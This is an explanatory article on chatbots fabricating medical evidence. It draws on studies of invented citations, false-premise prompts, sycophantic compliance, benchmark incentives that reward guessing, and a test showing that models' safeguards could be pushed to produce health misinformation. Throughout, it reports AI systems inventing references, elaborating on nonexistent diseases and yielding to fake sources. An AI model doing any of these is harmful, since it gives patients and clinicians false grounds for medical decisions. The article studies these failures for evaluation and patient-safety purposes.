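# AI-fabricated medical evidence in health content and consumer chatbots

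## What is fabricated medical evidence, and how does it reach patients?

Fabricated medical evidence is a study, statistic, clinical guideline, dose or disease that a text presents as established although it has no basis in the research and guidance that scientists and health bodies have published. Some of it now comes from artificial intelligence (AI) writing tools, especially chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. These chatbots answer typed questions in fluent prose, and a large share of the public asks them about symptoms, test results and treatments.

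In August 2025, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy, a team at two English hospital trusts, asked nine chatbots six questions of the kind patients type, such as what the risks of gallbladder removal are (*Trust, truth and transparency*, 2026). They asked each question once plainly and once with a request for references, then assessed the 1,249 references the chatbots gave. Five of the chatbots gave no fake references. The fakes from the other four included nonexistent articles with plausible titles and invented web addresses at reputable institutions such as the Mayo Clinic.

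A patient has good reason to believe such a page, because the hospital is real and the topic matches the question they just asked. A doctor glancing at it might not do better. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for 300 references on the intensive care of brain injury, stroke and similar conditions. Many of the fake references had plausible author names, recognisable journal titles and coherent volume and page numbers, so readers could tell them from real ones only by deliberately searching several databases. *AI misuse of retracted literature*, which compared three chatbots on stem cell research, found that ChatGPT's invented titles were shortened versions of existing ones or closely resembled them. Most of Grok 3's invented titles came with an author, a year and a journal.

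### Models, references and identifiers

A language model is a program that has learned from trillions of words of text to predict which words come next. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* describes how software turns the text into small units called tokens and assigns each one a position in a mathematical space, where words that tend to occur together are close to each other. For example, "dog" is near "puppy" and far from "dinosaur". A chatbot adds a conversation window to such a model.

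A memory-only answer is one the model writes from its training alone. With retrieval, the software first searches the web or a database, and the model writes its answer from the results. Seifi and Seyfi compare retrieval to giving a physician access to UpToDate, a clinical reference work, rather than asking for recall from medical school.

When a chatbot answers without searching the web, any reference list it gives afterward is newly generated text, not a record of where the answer came from. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2* (Uçar, Bostan and colleagues, 2026) tested the three chatbots without web search on twenty questions about the skin disease rosacea, taken from the public question site Quora. The researchers then asked each chatbot for full citations of the external references it had used, although none had looked any up. ChatGPT-5.2 and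 DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied a list every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions.

A reference is the set of details that lets a reader find a publication. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked seven of these details: title, authors, year, journal, volume, pages and PMID. The PMID is a paper's number in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical research. The other common identifier is the DOI, a code that doi.org turns into a link.

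Checking that a reference's identifier works is a poor test of whether the reference is genuine, even though each identifier should lead to only one publication. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a study of mental health topics, GPT-4o attached DOIs to 33 invented references. Twelve of the DOIs did not work, and 21 opened real articles on unrelated subjects. A reader who sees a genuine journal page and does not compare the titles will take the reference for real. Seifi and Seyfi found three references with identifiers that resolved correctly among 85 invented ones, which they consider the most dangerous case.

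The answers to patients' questions often depend on guidelines and doses as well as single studies. In a clinical guideline, a professional society or public body reviews the research on a condition and recommends how to treat it. A dose range runs from the smallest amount of a drug likely to work to the largest considered safe, and it can vary with age, weight and kidney function. A chatbot can get either one wrong without inventing a reference. If a sentence begins "guidelines recommend" but doesn't name a guideline, the reader has no source to look up.

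### Three separate failures

Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, suggest checking whether the source for any AI health answer exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the person's situation and intended action. Their paper is conceptual and contains no data, but the three checks are useful because each covers a problem that the others don't.

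A reference is fabricated if its source does not exist, as with the made-up Mayo Clinic pages. It is inaccurate, a less serious fault, if the publication is real but the author, year or journal is wrong. Seifi and Seyfi point out that a misspelled author name does not change how much weight a clinician gives a paper, whereas a trial that never took place is not evidence for anything.

An unsupported claim comes with a citation to a real source, but the source does not contain the claimed finding. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that a tablet prevents strokes and cites a real trial that measured only blood pressure. The link works and every detail of the reference is correct, so the patient can find the error only by reading the trial and understanding what it measured.

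Medical advice can also be wrong regardless of what it cites. Seifi and Seyfi describe an earlier evaluation in which ChatGPT recommended treating raised pressure inside the skull with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body and with electrical stimulation deep in the brain. Neither treatment is indicated for that condition. Checking references would not expose such a mistake. Finding one takes a clinician or a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader, often another model, uses to score an answer. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes work with hundreds of physicians to write such rubrics for the company's models.

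The rosacea study shows that chatbots can give largely correct advice while citing papers that do not exist. A dermatologist who did not know which chatbot had written which answer scored accuracy on a five-point scale. ChatGPT-5.2 averaged 4.35 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 4.40, although both cited fabricated papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom cited anything, averaged the lowest score, 3.90. One dermatologist's scores on twenty questions are a small basis for ranking chatbots.

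Much of the literature uses "hallucination" to mean convincing but false output from a language model, but studies disagree on what it covers. Uçar and colleagues count only references for which they could find no publication. Sidhu and colleagues also count real sources that are irrelevant to the question. Seifi and Seyfi count every bibliographic error, including typing mistakes, and report that 55% of their references were hallucinated. Their fabrication rate, the share of references that do not exist, was 28%. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which errors the study counted.

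### Routes to the patient

Fabricated medical evidence reaches patients most directly through a chatbot's answers. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 61% of recent users of AI for health had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Copilot. People also ask on behalf of others. OpenAI estimates that Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*. Sometimes the question itself contains the fabrication. If someone has read about a non-existent disease and asks how to treat it, a chatbot that accepts the premise will add symptoms and remedies.

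Search summaries, the AI-written answers that appear above ordinary search results (such as Google's AI Overviews), reach people who never chose to consult a chatbot. In the Gallup survey, 55% of recent users had used AI tools built into web search. The full audience is probably larger. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 68% of adults had used a search engine to look for health information in the past year, and noted that many of them may be getting AI-generated information without looking for it.

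Readers of chatbot-written health articles, leaflets and official documents see only the name of a hospital, newspaper or agency. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2024 Australian study that compared a ChatGPT-written leaflet on gallbladder surgery with one written by a surgeon. The model used is long out of date, but the practice is easy to copy. Patients produce such documents too. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease who had ChatGPT find studies, trials and case reports, turned them into a cited literature review, and used it to win an insurance appeal. OpenAI presents the case as a success, but it also shows that references gathered by a chatbot can reach people who decide on treatment.

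The longest route to patients runs through the medical literature. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article on the nursing website Nurse.org, recounts an investigation published in *Nature*. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She uploaded two fake papers about it to a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review. The papers thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" and stated outright that they were made up. Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini still presented bixonimania as a real condition, and Perplexity gave one user a figure of 90,000 sufferers worldwide. Three researchers in India then cited the preprints as legitimate sources in the journal *Cureus*, and their paper was retracted after the hoax came to light.

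Two of the three questions above would not have exposed bixonimania. The preprints about it existed and described the disease, so a chatbot that cited them would have given a real reference that supported its claim. Only asking whether the preprints were credible would have revealed the problem.

### How many people ask, and how many check

About half of American adults (51%) used AI chatbots for any purpose in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Gallup, KFF and Pew have each asked about health in particular. KFF polled in early spring and again in May (KFF, 2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports Pew's results (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). OpenAI has also published its own survey.

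| Survey | When | What it counted | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese (Gallup) | October–December 2025 | Have used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | Used AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | Use AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew) | June 2026 | Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
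| OpenAI | Published January 2026 | Used AI for health or healthcare in the past three months | 60% |

The independent polls give fairly similar results, between a quarter and a third, even though their questions differ widely. OpenAI's figure is far higher. This may be partly because the company counts more as healthcare, including bills, claims and denials, and it also has a commercial interest in a large number. The independent range is safer to rely on. Monthly use for health has nearly doubled since June 2024, when KFF put it at 17%.

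In Pew's survey, a quarter of all adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use was most common among adults under 30, at 44%, compared with 17% of those 65 and older.

The best figures for the rest of the world come from OpenAI. In January 2026 it reported that roughly 200 million people, one in four of its more than 800 million regular users, asked about healthcare each week, and that more than 40 million asked every day. By July it put the weekly number above 300 million. Some of these conversations are about insurance or appointments and rarely call for citing a study.

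Far less is known about how often people check a chatbot's answers. None of these polls reports how many people open the references or compare them with the answer. The closest figures are from KFF's first poll, in which 58% of those who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Those visits may correct bad advice, but they don't measure checking, because a patient may never mention the chatbot. KFF's second poll asked directly about verifying information and found that 36% regularly followed up with a health professional, but the question was put to people who use social media for health, so the result may not hold for chatbot users.

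Trust is also a poor guide to behaviour. In the Gallup survey, only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, yet 14% had skipped a visit to a provider because of it in the past 30 days. KFF found that 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly felt able to tell true from false in what chatbots gave them, compared with 51% of those who use it occasionally or never. Regular users may not actually be better at this, and Peng and Feng warn against treating self-reported confidence as a measure of skill. They also suspect that when a paper is hard to check because it is paywalled or technical, seeing the citation may be enough to stop people looking further.

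## Why do chatbots invent medical evidence?

When a model answers from memory alone, it writes one token at a time. It uses billions of numerical settings fixed in training to calculate how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that this process produces plausible continuations without retrieving verified facts.

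### A reference, piece by piece

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot for a study of ginger as a remedy for nausea after gallbladder surgery. The most likely continuation is text that looks like a reference, so the model begins with a surname. It gives the highest probabilities to names that often appear near words such as "nausea" and "anaesthesia" in its training text, and the name it produces may well belong to a real anaesthetist. It then adds the initials that usually go with that surname and a year in which such research was common.

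The model has a strong pattern to follow for the title, because many real papers have titles of the form "Effect of A on B after C: a randomised controlled trial". It can fill the gaps with words from the patient's question. The title then makes a handful of anaesthesia and surgery journals likely. Journal and year together narrow down the volume, since many journals start a new volume every year. Page numbers follow hardly any pattern, so the model can only supply digits of the usual length. A DOI begins with a publisher code, which the model may reproduce correctly, and ends with characters that are much harder to predict.

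Each piece of the reference depends on the pieces before it, so they fit together well. The anaesthetist and the journal exist, and somebody could have run the trial. If nobody did, the reference is fabricated even though almost every part of it is genuine. The same process probably explains the invented mental health references whose DOIs opened real articles on other subjects, because a string with the right publisher code and number of digits will sometimes belong to another paper.

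A model also has more chances to make a mistake in a long reference. If it got each of seven details right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all seven right in only about 70% of references (0.95⁷). Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so this is a rough guide.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example similar to a medical citation. The researchers asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles were plausible for a computer scientist in this field, but every title and year was wrong.

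Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots make these errors because they are fitted to the patterns of language, and some facts follow no pattern. They reject the explanation that the errors come from producing text one word at a time, pointing out that people also speak one word at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

A model trained on enough text rarely misspells a word because spelling follows patterns. But a person's birthday can't be inferred from their name, so a model that didn't learn the date in training has to guess from 365 equally plausible answers.

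Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors. The model sorts them: any statement to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold counts as valid. The researchers prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid answers and E the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. For a birthday, E is 364 and V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know"), so V/E is tiny. The first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small as well. If nothing in the training text separates true birthdays from false ones, sorting them is a coin toss and about half the verdicts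 are wrong. The formula then puts the error rate in writing close to 100%.

The result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes and includes many examples of "I don't know". Real training text has plenty of mistakes, which can only make the problem worse.

It follows that, for arbitrary facts of this kind, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items appear only once in a sample, many others probably did not appear at all. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already applied this idea to language models, and its opening example of hallucination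 was references to articles that do not exist.

Models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a national capital wrong, because the training text repeats them constantly. They are much more likely to get a date wrong if it appeared in only one obituary. Similarly, they probably make fewer errors about a landmark trial that thousands of papers cite than about a small case series on a rare disease.

References don't fit the theory as neatly as birthdays do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*. Researchers publish to be noticed, so a paper's details usually recur on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Few references should therefore be one-off facts, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. The researchers suggest,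 but did not test, that the fault may lie in how a neural network stores such details, which is less reliable than a database of titles filled from the same text. They compare the problem to counting letters, which models do badly because they process tokens instead of letters. Rarity probably raises the risk of a fabricated reference, but frequent mention does not eliminate it.

### Why guessing pays

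Developers train a model further before they release it, which removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues explain why so many remain by looking at how developers grade their models. Most standard tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model scores higher on average by guessing. This is true even when its best answer has only a 10% chance of being right, as it might for the year of a little-known trial. Over a hundred such questions, a model that always guesses gets about 10 points and makes about 90 false statements. The test ranks it above a model that always abstains, which makes no false statements but scores 0.

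If every wrong answer loses L points, the same guess has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × L, which is negative when L is greater than 1/9. In general, a guess has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Cost of a wrong answer | A guess pays if its chance of being right exceeds | Average score of a 10% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
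| 0 | 0% | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 | −1.0 |

Abstaining scores 0 in every row. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error can do, and even the penalty in the bottom row may be too lenient for an invented drug dose.

The scoring rule determines which of two OpenAI models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, but if each error loses a point, it scores about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

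Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Graders following WildBench's instructions may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

They also tested a simple way to reduce errors on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the researchers added a scoring rule to each question equivalent to losing one point per error, the method raised every model's score. Under the equivalent of a 3-point or 9-point penalty, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse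 than if they had never answered.

### Objections to the incentive argument

This evidence shows that the usual tests reward guessing, but not that they made today's chatbots guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. The SimpleQA experiment shows what a developer who cared about accuracy scores would choose, but it did not observe any developer's actual choice. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and a company that trains its own models can penalise errors however public leaderboards score them.

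The mathematical result also applies only to models whose probabilities still match their training text, and further training can break that match. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and say that a well-trained model should match that text poorly. Differences between products support their view. Five of the nine chatbots that Sidhu and colleagues tested gave no fake references, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly declined to name any references in the rosacea study. Developers can suppress the tendency to invent references, but their chatbots then give fewer answers.

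The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that the idea isn't new. The objection is fair, and Kalai and colleagues themselves trace error penalties to work from 1970, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

A more serious difficulty for medicine is that real answers are seldom simply right, wrong or withheld. One reply about a drug may contain a correct dose, an outdated warning and a fabricated reference, and qualify some of it with "probably". Kalai and colleagues call their three-way scheme deliberately simple and would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess". They also acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident an answer needs to be.

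The argument concerns what a model does when it is uncertain. Chatbots also produce false medical statements because the user's message contains one.

### A false premise in the question

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested this in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researchers wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test, and submitted them to leading models. They then repeated the test with a one-line reminder in the prompt that the information provided might be inaccurate.

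The figures appear in Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). Physicians designed 300 cases, and six models responded to them. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. A response passed if it expressed doubt, flagged a possible error or left the detail out, so a pass does not always mean the model recognized the detail as invented.

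| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o (best) | 53% | 23% |

The worst performer, a distilled DeepSeek model (a smaller model trained on a larger one's output), hallucinated in more than 80% of cases without the warning. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said that the warning cut errors "nearly in half". The average error rate fell by only a third, though GPT-4o's fell by more than Klang's description suggests. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, had no real effect. This makes sense if the false premise has already made the wrong answer the most likely one, because less randomness would only make the model choose it more often.

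One invented term may have such an effect because models continue a text the way similar texts usually continue. A message that mentions a syndrome as an established diagnosis resembles the many genuine texts that go on to explain the syndrome. The warning makes a continuation that questions the term more likely. The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current chatbots.

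Testing chatbots with questions about things that don't exist has spread because it makes grading simple. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on 100 orthodontics questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist. Any substantial elaboration on those nonexistent things is unsupported, so graders don't have to search the literature to prove it.

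In February 2026 the Mount Sinai group published a follow-up study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that the group ran more than a million prompts containing false medical claims. Some were health myths from Reddit, and others were real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added. One altered summary told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) says that the discharge summaries misled models more often than the social media posts did. A falsehood in the style of a hospital document is therefore more dangerous than the same kind of falsehood in casual language, particularly for patients who paste their medical paperwork into a chatbot. *Accessing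 LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions.

### Agreement at the expense of accuracy

A model that elaborates on an invented disease might simply lack information that contradicts it. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) ruled out this explanation by using facts their models could recall. Earlier tests had shown that the five models could match drugs' generic and brand names almost perfectly. The researchers then made requests that only make sense if the two names refer to different drugs. A patient might unwittingly do the same by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, when Tylenol is acetaminophen.

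GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 such requests, and Llama3-8B with 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, but in fewer than half the cases. When the prompt allowed the models to refuse and reminded them to recall the relevant facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the requests and explained why, so they already had the necessary knowledge.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the later stages of training, in which developers use people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. A reply that does what the user asked looks more helpful than one that disputes the question. Sycophancy is a serious limit on Kalai and colleagues' account, because the models were not guessing at something they couldn't recall. Both groups still blame rewards, though Kalai and colleagues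 point to test scores that favour answering over abstaining, while Chen and colleagues point to ratings that favour compliance over correction. Chen and colleagues tested models that are now old, and their sample of 50 drug pairs is narrow.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, examined how models respond when a user backs a false claim with invented sources. They took 500 medical questions with verified answers, had a model write a plausible false claim for each, and had a physician check the claims. They then tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in 1.2 million trials. The user cited a fake journal article in some trials, fabricated guidelines from a fictitious organisation in others, and no source in the rest. The user made the false claim either in the opening message or as a challenge after the model had answered correctly.

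| Support for the false claim | Model gave in: claim in the opening message | Model gave in: claim made after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One fake article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Fabricated guidelines | 3.08% | 5.67% |

Invented evidence made an opening message more persuasive but a later challenge less persuasive, possibly because the models spent more of their written reasoning evaluating the fake source when it came after their own answer. Not every model followed this pattern; in Qwen2.5-72B, a fake article raised the rate after a correct answer from 7.9% to 12.6%.

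Users who claimed to be physicians were the most persuasive overall after a correct answer, succeeding in 9.0% of trials, compared with 5.1% for laypeople. The specific question mattered more than the model, so a different set of questions could give quite different rates. An earlier study that drew on the same question collection found more sycophancy in opening messages than in later challenges, whereas this study found the reverse.

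These rates are far below Mount Sinai's, but the two experiments measured different things. Ping and colleagues challenged models on established facts, many of which the models could state correctly, whereas no model can recall facts about a disease that someone has just made up. The results also need caution because GPT-OSS-120B, one of the five models tested, graded every response, including its own, and had the lowest rate after a challenge, 0.4%. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 480 trials. The study included no commercial chatbot, and it is uncertain how far the pattern applies to ChatGPT or Gemini.

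### The wording of a patient's question

A question can influence the answer even if it contains nothing false. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of real clinical trials and asked about the treatments in positive and negative terms. A pair of questions might be "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?". Another model then judged whether each answer described the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

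When the researchers asked the same positively worded question twice, the two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence in 76.2% of pairs. When they asked one positive and one negative version, agreement fell to 72.0%. Wording therefore had a real but small effect, about four percentage points. More surprisingly, almost a quarter of pairs disagreed even when the question and evidence were the same, though in some of these one answer was definite and the other was "uncertain".

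Wording mattered more in longer conversations, in which the simulated patient mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, then announced a decision. Agreement was 78.4% for identically worded questions and 70.7% for oppositely worded ones. Plain language made the models no more susceptible to this effect than technical language did. That is reassuring for patients who don't know medical terms, but every model was given the right trials. A chatbot that does its own search might find different papers when the question is in plain language.

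The models cited nearly the same articles when the wording changed. Two patients could therefore receive conflicting conclusions with nearly the same genuine references, and neither could tell which conclusion to believe by checking that the papers exist.

### Fabrication on purpose

People can also deliberately make a chatbot produce false health information. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, a study across several medical centres, tested whether the safeguards of seven models would prevent this and found all seven substantially vulnerable. They included DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Microsoft Copilot, which performed best at diagnosis and at analysing medical records, so medical skill did not indicate resistance to misuse. A warning line like Mount Sinai's would not help much here, because anyone who configures a chatbot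 to mislead patients can leave it out.

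## How often do the references not exist?

Researchers began counting invented medical references within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023), Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short papers for a general audience, each with at least three references and their PubMed IDs. Of the 115 references, 47% did not exist, 46% were real but had wrong details, and 7% were accurate. ChatGPT fabricated references more often in papers on healthcare disparities (66%) than in papers on prevention (36%).

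Other early results varied widely. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention an earlier count of 16%. Walters and Wilder checked 636 citations in literature reviews written by ChatGPT and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist, according to the review article *AI-assisted peer review*. A 2024 comparison cited in Uçar and colleagues' rosacea study put the rate at 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini.

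All these models are obsolete, so their fabrication rates are not a reliable guide to the chatbots patients can use today. The early work still shows why a single rate can mislead, since GPT-3.5 fabricated 40%, 47% and 55% of its references in three studies that gave it different tasks.

### Answers from memory

The largest recent test, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers models released between March 2023 and May 2026. The researchers took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full. None of the models could search. The researchers then checked four indexes of published research for every title the models gave and reviewed the possible matches by hand.

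Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that was in none of the indexes. That average covers old and new models of very different sizes, so it doesn't describe any one chatbot. The five models released in 2026 had a combined fabrication rate of 35.3%. Across all 26 models, the rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model that never named a real paper with a working identifier.

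Claude Opus 4.8's low rate is partly due to refusals. It declined 52.1% of the requests, responding that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Of the references it gave, 21.3% did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever declined and had a fabrication rate of 13.0%, the lowest of any model that nearly always answered. Out of 100 requests, Opus 4.8 would return about 10 fakes and 38 real papers, and Sonnet 4.5 about 13 fakes and at least 84 real papers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a fake reference does. The comparison is rough because the models did not all receive the same passages equally often.

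Topaz and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of responses. Their other figures imply a fabrication rate between 13% and 24% for the model.

Even when a model named a real paper, it often got the authors wrong. In references with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically correct and the co-authors were made up. A search for the title will still find the paper.

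For every developer represented by models of several sizes, the smallest model had the lowest share of references that were real papers with working identifiers. The share was 13.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.6% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Meta's Llama 4, it was 2.2% for the smaller model and 36.5% for the larger one.

The fabricated references were also nearly always new. Fifty of the passages already contained a fabricated reference when they were published, and the models almost never reproduced that reference. A list of known fake papers would therefore do little to protect patients.

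Seifi and Seyfi tested the paid web versions of three chatbots in March 2026, with search switched off. For each of ten topics in intensive care for brain injury and stroke, they asked each one for exactly ten journal articles from 2020 or later and told it not to fabricate any. Of the 300 references, 55% had some error and 28% did not exist, with large differences between the three models.

| Model | References with any error | References that did not exist |
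|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

The gap in fabrication between Grok-4 and GPT-5.3 may be due to chance. References in the same answer tend to be good or bad together, and once Seifi and Seyfi accounted for this, the difference was no longer statistically significant. DeepSeek-V3's advantage over both remained significant.

Results by topic were erratic. On raised pressure inside the skull, Grok-4 made no errors, while seven of GPT-5.3's ten references did not exist. On methods of monitoring the injured brain, nine of Grok-4's ten references were fabricated. Across the three models, the fabrication rate was lowest (6.7%) for blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, which has several large trials, and highest (50.0%) for brain monitoring, which has no large trials. This fits the theory that models make more errors about facts that appeared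 rarely in their training data. But each model was tested on each topic only once, and Seifi and Seyfi call their explanation exploratory.

They also checked whether a missing identifier is a sign of a fake reference. Of the 85 invented references, 46 (54.1%) had no DOI or PMID, 36 had one that was wrong or broken, and three had one that resolved. Only 14.1% of accurate references lacked an identifier. A missing identifier is therefore a reason for suspicion, since these figures imply that about 45% of the references without one were fake, compared with about 20% of those with one.

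The three identifiers that resolved are puzzling because Seifi and Seyfi accepted an identifier as correct only if it led to a real publication with the cited title and authors. It is hard to see how an invented reference could meet that test, so some of the three may be classification errors.

The rosacea study's questions are closer to what patients ask. Without search enabled, the share of references per question that did not exist ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Uçar and colleagues checked 298 references but give no overall rate for these two chatbots, and the ranges may leave out answers with no fabricated references.

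An overlapping team ran almost the same test in the same week of December 2025, and this time ChatGPT did far better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?*, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) also put twenty questions from Quora to ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek, with the same follow-up request for sources. ChatGPT gave references for every question, and none were fake. DeepSeek gave fake references in only two answers, and Claude gave no references for ten questions.

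The scabies study even used the stricter definition, counting a real paper as hallucinated if two of its main details were wrong. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT searched for sources, which the study's default settings may have allowed. Another is that scabies is a major public health problem with plenty of official pages to cite. The two papers do not show which explanation is correct.

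### Answers from a search

Sidhu and colleagues tested nine chatbots on surgical questions, and their results suggest that search may affect how often references are fake. Grok 3 (34%), DeepSeek DeepThink (25%), DeepSeek R1 (10%) and ChatGPT-5 (2%) gave fake or irrelevant references. These four were also the only ones that cited nothing until asked for references. The other five (ChatGPT-5 Think, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and two versions of Perplexity) cited sources without being asked in nearly every answer and gave no fake references.

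The most likely explanation is that the five were searching, and so had links to show. This is an inference, because Sidhu and colleagues do not report the search settings. ChatGPT-5 probably did search once someone asked it for references, because it gave about 74 with hardly any fakes. Many were poor sources, though, and it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers.

The high rates in that study come from small samples. Grok 3 gave only about 29 references in total, while Perplexity's research mode gave more than 400. Three clinicians rated the quality of Grok 3's genuine references 4.28 out of 5, higher than Grok 4's, so a patient who checked one or two and found respectable sources would have had no reason to suspect the rest.

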